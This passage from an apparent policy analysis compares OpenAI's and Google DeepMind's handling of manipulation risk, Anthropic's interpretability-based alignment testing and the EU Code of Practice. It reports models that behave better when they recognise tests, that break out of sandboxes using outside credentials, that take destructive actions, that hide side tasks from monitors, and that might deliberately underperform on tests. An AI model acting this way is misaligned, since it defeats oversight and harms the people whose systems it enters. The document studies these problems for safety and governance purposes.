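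Experts disagreed about the decision. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, collected several responses. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other policy institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Her objection concerns the definition of severe harm as much as the category, since counting deaths and dollars does not show who is most exposed.

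Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to them. GPT-4o's marginal move from low to medium fits that description, but the timing does not show that this result caused the change, and OpenAI gave no sign that it had.

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Fortune anonymously that it was reasonable for the company to deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn also mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Persuasive ability can therefore do good, and a high persuasion score alone is weak evidence of harm, but OpenAI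 tracks biology and hacking skills even though they also have good uses.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He also had OpenAI's own model o3 evaluate it, and the output recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of the problem. His objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* was that this works only for moderately persuasive models. If a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, no response by society at large could cope with it, and a developer needs to be tracking the risk long before then. This seems the better argument. OpenAI's alternatives are reasonable for the level GPT-4o had reached, but they do not include any way of finding out when a model has gone past it.

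### Google DeepMind goes the other way

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold for the risk, which it calls a critical capability level. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if that misuse could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

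The new name avoids one problem with "persuasion", which also covers influence that few people would call harmful, such as a chatbot using accurate evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. DeepMind's threshold covers behaviour as well as belief and considers the effects of a series of interactions, whereas OpenAI had mostly measured opinions after one exposure.

The threshold is imprecise, since words such as "substantially" and "severe" still leave much to DeepMind's judgement, but it does oblige the company to decide whether a model has reached it. Two leading developers had thus considered much the same risk in the same year, and a reader comparing their system cards could no longer expect to find that risk covered in both.

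### The Frontier Governance Framework

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents on 28 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It serves as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and as the public summary of the one required by the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI appears not to have revised it since. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

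The new document covers the four systemic risks specified in the EU code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The document also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. Following California's definition of catastrophic risk, severe harm includes a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

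OpenAI divides the other three risks into tiers. In cyber offence, a tier 1 model gives help equivalent to public resources or some technical assistance with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model removes existing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The table gives examples for each tier, and CBRN and loss of control have similar tables.

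The chapter on tiers has a heading for harmful manipulation but no table. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the risk area is so new, and says "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it has not described a tier. It believes that measures such as monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing the model beforehand. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but that its method for assessing manipulation is at an early stage.

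The novelty of the area is a weak reason for having no tiers. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but it published them with a warning that they might change. The area wasn't entirely new to OpenAI either. It had published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and tested a model against them in 2024, and it could have reprinted those levels with the same warning.

A better argument for monitoring is that an influence operation depends on fake accounts, distribution and coordination as well as good writing, and an experiment with a single article will miss most of that. OpenAI can look for groups of accounts working together on its own service, and it publishes some of what it finds. Its *Safety* page lists a report of 8 October 2026 on disrupting "false front" operations.

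But monitoring begins only once the model is in use, and it catches only activity investigators recognise. Once a campaign has copied a model's text to another website, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether anyone believed it. A chatbot could also gradually manipulate someone in private conversation without any coordinated campaign, a harm that OpenAI's broad definition could include.

Developers can also test for coordinated campaigns before release, as Anthropic did with its simulated influence campaign for Claude Opus 5.5. Such a simulation can show whether the model is able to carry out a campaign, as OpenAI's own tests do for hacking, but it cannot predict how the public will react.

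OpenAI has restored the category's name and again publicly acknowledges that the risk is among the most serious, but it has not restored the evaluation. Under the framework's general rule, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which it judges by reviewing the tiers for each risk. Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI's leaders could still use the rule to stop a release if they were worried enough, but no test result would oblige them to consider it. The 2023 framework did specify a result that would have blocked a release, although it would have been hard to measure.

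The heading may still have some effect. OpenAI has committed to assessing the framework's adequacy at least every 12 months, and a section where it admits to having no settled method is an obvious place to start. Regulators can also more easily ask what OpenAI has done about the risk now that its own document lists it.

### Whether persuasion can be measured

On 15 June 2026, eighteen days after OpenAI published the framework, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

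The comparison with experts makes this a more demanding test than OpenAI's. In 2024, GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than human speakers, and its text roughly matched professional articles. The results are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, tasks and measures, but the contrast suggests that Etzioni was right about the trend. The donations are also stronger evidence that an argument worked than survey answers are, because people often say they have changed their minds when they have nothing to lose.

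It is therefore hard to argue that persuasion cannot be measured before release, since researchers can compare a model with skilled humans and observe what people do as a result. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, a system that beats debate champions would be above the medium level's "typical human-written content". It is impossible to say whether it would be close to the high level, because OpenAI never explained how much more persuasive that level's benchmark, a country-wide change agent, is than a professional.

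Defenders of OpenAI's decision can still reply that the "measurable" criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and that getting someone to donate in an experiment is very different from stealing an election. Someone who gives money after a conversation may also have been persuaded by good reasons and be glad of it later. To measure manipulation, researchers would have to judge whether the model used deception or pressure, and whether the person was worse off. A developer could begin by testing the same model for both how much it changes people's behaviour and whether it will use dishonest means when told to succeed. Neither test would give a probability of national catastrophe, but tests of biological knowledge don't either, and developers still use them to decide which safeguards a model needs.

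### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI may have another chance to settle the matter in the Preparedness Framework itself, because it announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and that most of the text dated from 2023. OpenAI had just found that its unreleased model Astra might be at the critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that outside organisations would take part in the revision.

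Reports conflict about who inside OpenAI now looks after the framework. The 2023 version gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Constantin (2026) noted in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular subjects. OpenAI's spokesperson listed research leaders for the three tracked categories in version 2 of the framework (cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement), all of whom report to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. The spokesperson did not list anyone for manipulation, though someone may well be responsible for it.

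When OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, it paused some of the work on the model until stricter security was in place. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and stated that the model needed stronger safeguards. The framework would not have required any such step in response to a persuasion result, however alarming.

The rating was based on the April 2025 version of the framework, which the announcement linked to. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a critical level. At the time of the rating, OpenAI had only announced the update.

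The rewritten Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared yet, but OpenAI has published several related documents. On 16 September it introduced rules for disclosing incidents in which its models behave in unintended ways, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, sets out early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that OpenAI thinks developers should write before continuing a major training run. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify them, which may or may not be the rewritten Preparedness Framework. Its safety posts between 7 October and 9 November include an updated Model Spec but no new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes OpenAI's safeguards from research through internal use to public release.

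Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have more recently proposed a different approach to thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan for shared industry limits, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each level of capability. OpenAI suggests setting these levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The first threshold would prioritise monitorability, meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. Because perplexity measures general ability, a threshold based on it might make a developer stop and add safeguards without anyone having tested persuasion or any other particular risk. The other evaluations would have to test for those risks, and the proposal does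 not specify which evaluations to use.

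## Interpretability and alignment tests in Anthropic's system cards

In spring 2025, while OpenAI was removing persuasion from its framework, Anthropic was adding tests to its system cards that no rule required. The May card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment and a model welfare assessment. Model welfare concerns whether a model has experiences or interests that people should care about for the model's own sake.

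In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had used some tools from mechanistic interpretability, also for the first time. This branch of research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they produce its output.

| Card | Alignment assessment | Interpretability | Model welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | New | Not yet, by Anthropic's account | New |
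| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Yes | New | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, as a check on the alignment tests | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, as a check on the alignment tests | Yes |

The Opus 4 card also covered dangerous capabilities, violations of Anthropic's usage policy, reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) and the safety of agents that write code or operate a computer. By September 2026 the headings had become consistent. The Claude Mythos 5.1 card listed seven areas: evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework), cyber, safeguards and harmlessness, agentic safety, alignment, model welfare, and capabilities. Three weeks later, the summary of the Opus 5.5 card opened with the same areas in the same order.

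Interpretability is not one of the seven main headings, so someone who reads only those would not know that Anthropic had done any interpretability work. The Mythos 5.1 card covers it in about four of its 200-odd pages, under "White-box analyses of model internals", in the part of the alignment assessment about whether the assessment itself is reliable. This placement is sensible because interpretability is a method, and Anthropic mostly uses it to check results that it obtained in other ways.

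The interpretability tools described in Anthropic's system cards have changed more than the section headings. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section of interpretability follow-ups and another on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested. Three months later, Anthropic was using three techniques as practical tools for Opus 4.6: sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features; attribution graphs, which trace how those features contribute to an answer; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

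Model welfare takes up 27 pages of the Mythos 5.1 card, far more than interpretability. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances, offered it choices between tasks, and looked for signs of distress in training and in use. The most common concern in the interviews was that the model might be giving positive answers only because Anthropic had trained it to. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does much more on welfare than other developers, but warns that a model's answers depend heavily on the setting and that these interviews are obviously welfare assessments. Anthropic can also easily shorten the section, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, when it ran what it called a "streamlined" version.

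### How an interpretability evaluation works

A practical reason for Anthropic to look inside its models was that they had started to recognise its tests. Earlier cards had reported results from three extreme scenarios, in which a model has the opportunity to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Anthropic did not publish the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, because in all three scenarios the model often wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic also expected that the model was aware of being tested in many runs where it did not say so. Good behaviour in those scenarios would therefore have been weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

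An interpretability evaluation tries to get round this by changing what the model represents internally about its situation. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. **Find the activity linked to the concept.** As a model reads text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can run the model on prompts that obviously come from a test and on similar prompts that look like ordinary use, and subtract the average activations for ordinary use from the average for tests. The difference is a direction, *v*, that roughly stands for "this is a test". Alternatively, they can train a sparse autoencoder and look for a feature that becomes active on texts about testing or fakery.
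2. **Weaken or strengthen it.** While the model runs, the researchers replace the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + *αv*. A negative *α* weakens the concept and a positive one strengthens it. This is activation steering.
3. **Repeat a behavioural test.** The model goes through the same scenarios as before, with the steering switched on.
4. **Compare the rates.** If the model misbehaves more often with the concept weakened, its awareness of the test was probably holding it back. The researchers should also steer along random directions of the same size, because almost any interference can upset a model.

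Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger over Sonnet 4.5's training. The same features became active when the model read a series of emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote about being tested much less often, and in some cases it behaved badly more often.

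Steering provides better evidence than a transcript because researchers change one thing and measure the effect. A model that writes "this looks like a test" and then behaves well might have behaved well anyway. The steering result means that at least part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in those scenarios depended on the features Anthropic suppressed.

It is less clear that those features represent only suspicion. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and the name can be too narrow. A feature for "rationalism and AI safety" might also carry some of what the model has learned about why blackmail is wrong. If so, suppressing it would make the model less careful as well as less suspicious, and the rise in bad behaviour would overstate how much the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test. The rate of bad behaviour in the steered model also does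 not predict what users will see, because nobody uses that model.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, accepted that awareness of testing could explain a lot of the model's improvement on safety tests. He doubted that it was the main explanation, because the model also did better on tests that gave it too little context to recognise them as tests and that presented situations it could easily have met in real use. This argument doesn't depend on interpretability, but it does require tests that are indistinguishable from ordinary work, which are becoming hard to write.

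Results in later cards varied by model. According to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, suppressing internal representations of being tested increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. So a model can recognise a test without behaving much better because of it. Developers need to find out whether this is true of each new model, which they cannot do by counting how often it mentions tests.

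Anthropic has also used these methods to interpret bad behaviour it had already seen. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model was aware, while it acted, that the actions were transgressive. If so, more instruction about what is forbidden would probably not have helped much.

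### The 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported a score for evaluation awareness that does not come from steering. The score is based on the automated behavioural audit, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as the company's most comprehensive alignment test, with thousands of simulated scenarios. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings of the model's internal activity show no sign of evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness is unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

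Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness on 43% of its transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these percentages are hard to interpret. To reach a 6, the model must treat the situation as a test and also let that shape a substantive choice. The 43% is therefore not the share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test. That share could be a good deal higher, since some of the transcripts that scored between 2 and 5 may contain awareness with no visible effect. And where awareness did shape a choice, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether it made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. cheema credits the company with a serious effort to measure the problem, but points out that readers can't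 tell how far to discount the alignment results.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put models into a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios were impossible to solve without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

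Suspicion of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same awareness score, at 35% and 36%, but Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox more than six times as often. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from the audit, not the sandbox scenarios. Repeating the sandbox test while suppressing the model's representation of being tested would check this more directly, and Anthropic has had the technique since 2025.

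### What the results decide

Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, Anthropic reports in two kinds of document. A Risk Report contains the company's full argument about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. A system card gives a new model's test results and explains how the model changes that argument. The Mythos 5.1 card, for example, has a section on how the model affects the analysis in the latest Risk Report, and another that updates the "claims and core argument" on alignment. A reader needs both documents to judge the reasoning, but the public version of the August 2026 Risk Report is redacted.

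The policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, partly because that model still had several of the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

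The evidence for these judgments comes from tests of what the model can do. Some involve human participants, and others are automated tasks, such as designing RNA sequences or predicting whether the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Interpretability plays no visible part in either threshold.

Interpretability bears more directly on alignment risk, which Anthropic rates in words. It rated the risk "very low" for Opus 4.8 in May 2026, although the system card, as quoted by thezvi, said it was higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. On 1 September, with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which its models had got into other people's systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' behaviour therefore prompted the change, after a year in which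 Anthropic had also been studying their internals. Interpretability may well have influenced Anthropic's confidence, but the company does not appear to have named any interpretability finding that would raise the rating, delay a release or require a new safeguard.

A defined threshold does not guarantee a decision either. In Anthropic's simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for "Tier 2" harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the model scored near the top of what the test can measure and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, though Anthropic could have given the second before running the test. In his review of the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers about one of its autonomy threat models. Still, it is easier to argue with a company about a threshold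 it has published than about a finding with no stated consequence.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement. It had access for ten working days and used five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment and was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

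### Other developers and the readability of written reasoning

No other large developer appears to have made interpretability a regular part of its cards, although OpenAI and Google both research it. Their cards also tend to be shorter. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz compared that model's 150-page card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, where Google often mentioned a test without giving the result. He added that Anthropic also did this several times in its card. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's, and wanted every developer to run any test that one of them runs.

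OpenAI puts more emphasis on reading a model's written reasoning to find out why the model acts as it does. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can check that text for signs of deception or a plan to break the rules. How well this works is called monitorability. In its September 2026 documents, OpenAI treats the readability of written reasoning as a separate category, where the goal is to preserve the model's usefulness to a monitor.

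Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card has a section on "chain-of-thought controllability", the model's ability to control what appears in its written reasoning. This is closely related to monitorability, but the card places it under capabilities related to evading safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at this and at finishing a hidden side task without detection. Anthropic took both results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The word "monitorability" does not appear in the card's contents, so a regulator looking for it there could miss the relevant test.

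Reading a model's reasoning takes much less work than analysing its activations and does not require a team of interpretability researchers, but the model may leave out whatever determined its answer. Anthropic suspected, for example, that in many runs Haiku 4.5 was aware of being tested but did not write this down. Analysing activations can in principle reveal what the text omits. The two methods work best together, and if a reporting form accepted either one under a single heading, readers would lose the comparison between them. Neither method provides what procurement officials usually want from "traceability" in a federal contract or "explainability" on a vendor form.

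### Whether to require such tests

The best argument for requiring interpretability tests now is that behavioural tests are becoming less reliable. Anthropic has already withheld one set of results because it did not trust them, and Mythos 5.2 showed more signs of suspecting a test than earlier models did. If this trend continues, a developer could meet every existing reporting requirement with excellent scores that mostly reflect how well the model detects that it is being tested. Requiring developers to examine the model's internal activity would at least make them investigate that possibility.

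Anthropic has done such work repeatedly since September 2025, often with only weeks between models, which also answers the objection that it takes too long for a commercial release. But the work is voluntary, so the company can stop at any time. A regulator that relies on these analyses to judge whether the other results are trustworthy should be able to count on the next card including them.

Interpretability methods are still changing too quickly to standardise. Within about a year, Anthropic went from suppressing a handful of features, to a mixture of three tools, to a score assigned by a judge. A rule written in 2025 might have required feature suppression on the blackmail scenarios, but Anthropic soon stopped trusting those scenarios as a test of behaviour. Results from different developers would be even harder to compare, because each would choose its own features, layers and steering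 strengths. A developer who wanted a reassuring answer could try several combinations and report the mildest result. There is also no agreed way to check that a feature's label is accurate.

A fixed test could also become less informative if developers train models to pass it. If a regulator required models to score low on a particular internal sign of evaluation awareness, developers would be under pressure to train that sign away. The model might then represent the same awareness in a form the test missed, and the developer would pass while knowing less than before about whether the model recognises evaluations.

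These objections are convincing against a pass mark or a compulsory technique, but much weaker against a duty to disclose. Such a duty could require a developer to report whether it examined the model's internals, which behaviour it was trying to explain, what control it used, and how far the behaviour changed when it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. A developer that had done none of this could say so. The duty would not require agreement on which tool is best, and it would have produced the figure that cheema could not find in the Mythos 5.2 card.

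Checking the answers would be harder, because an ordinary testing arrangement like METR's uses the same kind of interface that customers use, which lets an outsider see what a model writes but not the activations behind it. To repeat a steering experiment, an auditor would need access to the model's internals, either directly or on the developer's machines, and these internals are among the assets that companies guard most closely.

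## The European Union's Code of Practice and its Model Report

Anthropic runs its interpretability tests voluntarily, but European Union law requires much of its other safety testing. The EU's AI Act, a general 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among these models.

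Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The evaluation must include conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Annex XI requires the provider's technical documentation to include a detailed description of its evaluations and their results and, where applicable, of its internal or external adversarial testing. Neither text specifies which attackers the testers should imitate or how much testing is enough.

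The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, hosts the full text on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

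Companies that sign this chapter commit to writing two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework is the Code's version of a safety framework, and the Model Report shows how the company applied it to a particular model. Both go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission requires companies to send them through a secure platform called EU SEND.

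### Signatories and non-signatories

Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the other two. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went far beyond the Act.

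Meta must still comply with Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that a non-signatory must show compliance by other means and tell the AI Office how its measures satisfy the law. The firm thinks the AI Office may in practice expect standards comparable to the Code's. It adds that holding a non-signatory to the Code itself would undermine the idea that signing is voluntary.

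Until harmonised European standards exist, Article 55 of the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that the article attaches to those formal technical standards, under which regulators will assume that a company following them is obeying the Act. CSET describes signing the Code as bringing the same presumption, which overstates the legal benefit. Signatories can still face fines, although Latham & Watkins note that the AI Office will take their commitments into account when it sets the amount.

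### The four compulsory risks

Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks", whatever its model is for:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model helps someone to cause;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

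Providers must also look for other systemic risks of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When they compile their list, they must draw on the Code's examples, which include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. A provider must then analyse any risk it identifies as systemic, but it decides for itself which ones qualify.

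The compulsory list was longer in the early drafts. The November 2024 draft had six entries, broadly the present four plus large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. The December draft narrowed discrimination to "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and dropped the separate entry for automated research. The March 2025 draft moved discrimination to a second list, of risks that providers could choose to consider. The final text is slightly stricter than the March draft. Providers must consider discrimination, but they need to test for it only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk of their model. Automated AI research remains in the text as a possible source of risk and as part of the definition of loss of control.

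European lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected to the March draft. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy are the foundations of the Act. They pointed out that the agreed definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions fundamental rights, and concluded that providers should have to assess such risks.

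The drafters could point to another part of the same definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Even an old, weak model can discriminate against job applicants, but only a very capable one can plan a sophisticated cyberattack. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, the experts who chaired the drafting called this link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition. They were arguing about which companies the rules should cover, not about discrimination, but the same reasoning supports a short compulsory list.

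This is a reasonable explanation for leaving discrimination off the list, but it does not address the lawmakers' complaint that the provider decides. A company with an interest in a quick release can conclude that discrimination is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities and run no tests for it. It must still describe in the Model Report how it identified risks, so the AI Office can challenge that conclusion. The Commission may also expect more than the Code's minimum. When its enforcement powers began, it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

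### Methods, rigour and elicitation

For each systemic risk, a provider must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so the standard should rise as the field improves. It gives these examples of methods:

- question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations and benchmarks;
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing;
- human uplift studies;
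- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it;
- simulations;
- proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests on classified material.

Providers may choose among these methods, but must always include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted. The Code therefore lists red-teaming only as an example, although the Act makes adversarial testing compulsory. Another rule in the Code closes most of this gap. Providers whose case for release depends on safeguards must test those safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as attempts to jailbreak the model or retrain it to stop refusing.

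The Code's standard of rigour has three parts. *Internal validity* means that a result is accurate within the test. Providers can support it by using large enough samples and keeping the test questions out of the training data. *External validity* means that the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. *Reproducibility* means that someone with the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results. Many published benchmark scores would be hard to defend on external validity, especially now that models often recognise tests.

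The Code also sets rules for elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Without these rules, a provider could get a reassuring score by testing carelessly. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the provider's own risk scenarios, and use tools like those the model will have in real products. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test.

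The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter. The closest provision is a rule that evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including its activations "as appropriate". The glossary also mentions reasoning traces that represent a model's "inner workings" as one way to support internal validity. "Explainability" appears once, where the Code lists a lack of it as a possible source of systemic risk. Anthropic could use its steering experiments as evidence that its other tests are valid, but a provider could also comply without ever examining activations.

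The Code gives more prominence to the readability of a model's written reasoning. A Model Report to the AI Office must describe material changes in the risk landscape, and one of the Code's examples is a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read.

### Independent external evaluators

Qualified external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to the provider's own tests. They may not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, so a firm that earned most of its income from one developer presumably could not test that developer's models. They are entitled to adequate access, information and time. For most risks and methods, the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing an evaluation. METR had only ten to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, although nothing indicates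 that it was working under the Code.

One of the two exceptions applies if the provider searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The provider may then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is probably necessary because good evaluators are scarce, but a provider that offers unattractive terms could also use it.

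The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences, on benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other reason to think it riskier. This is close to the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessment and has the same weakness, because the comparison is reliable only if the reference model was correctly judged safe. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

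After release, providers must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same "similarly safe" exception applies. Evaluators who follow some basic rules can publish their findings without fear of legal retaliation, and the provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

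### What a provider writes about cyber offence

Suppose a provider has a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. Before release, the provider must decide how much risk it will accept by defining measurable tiers of capability in its framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a sample tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose the new model solves 35% of them. The Model Report would need to cover the following.

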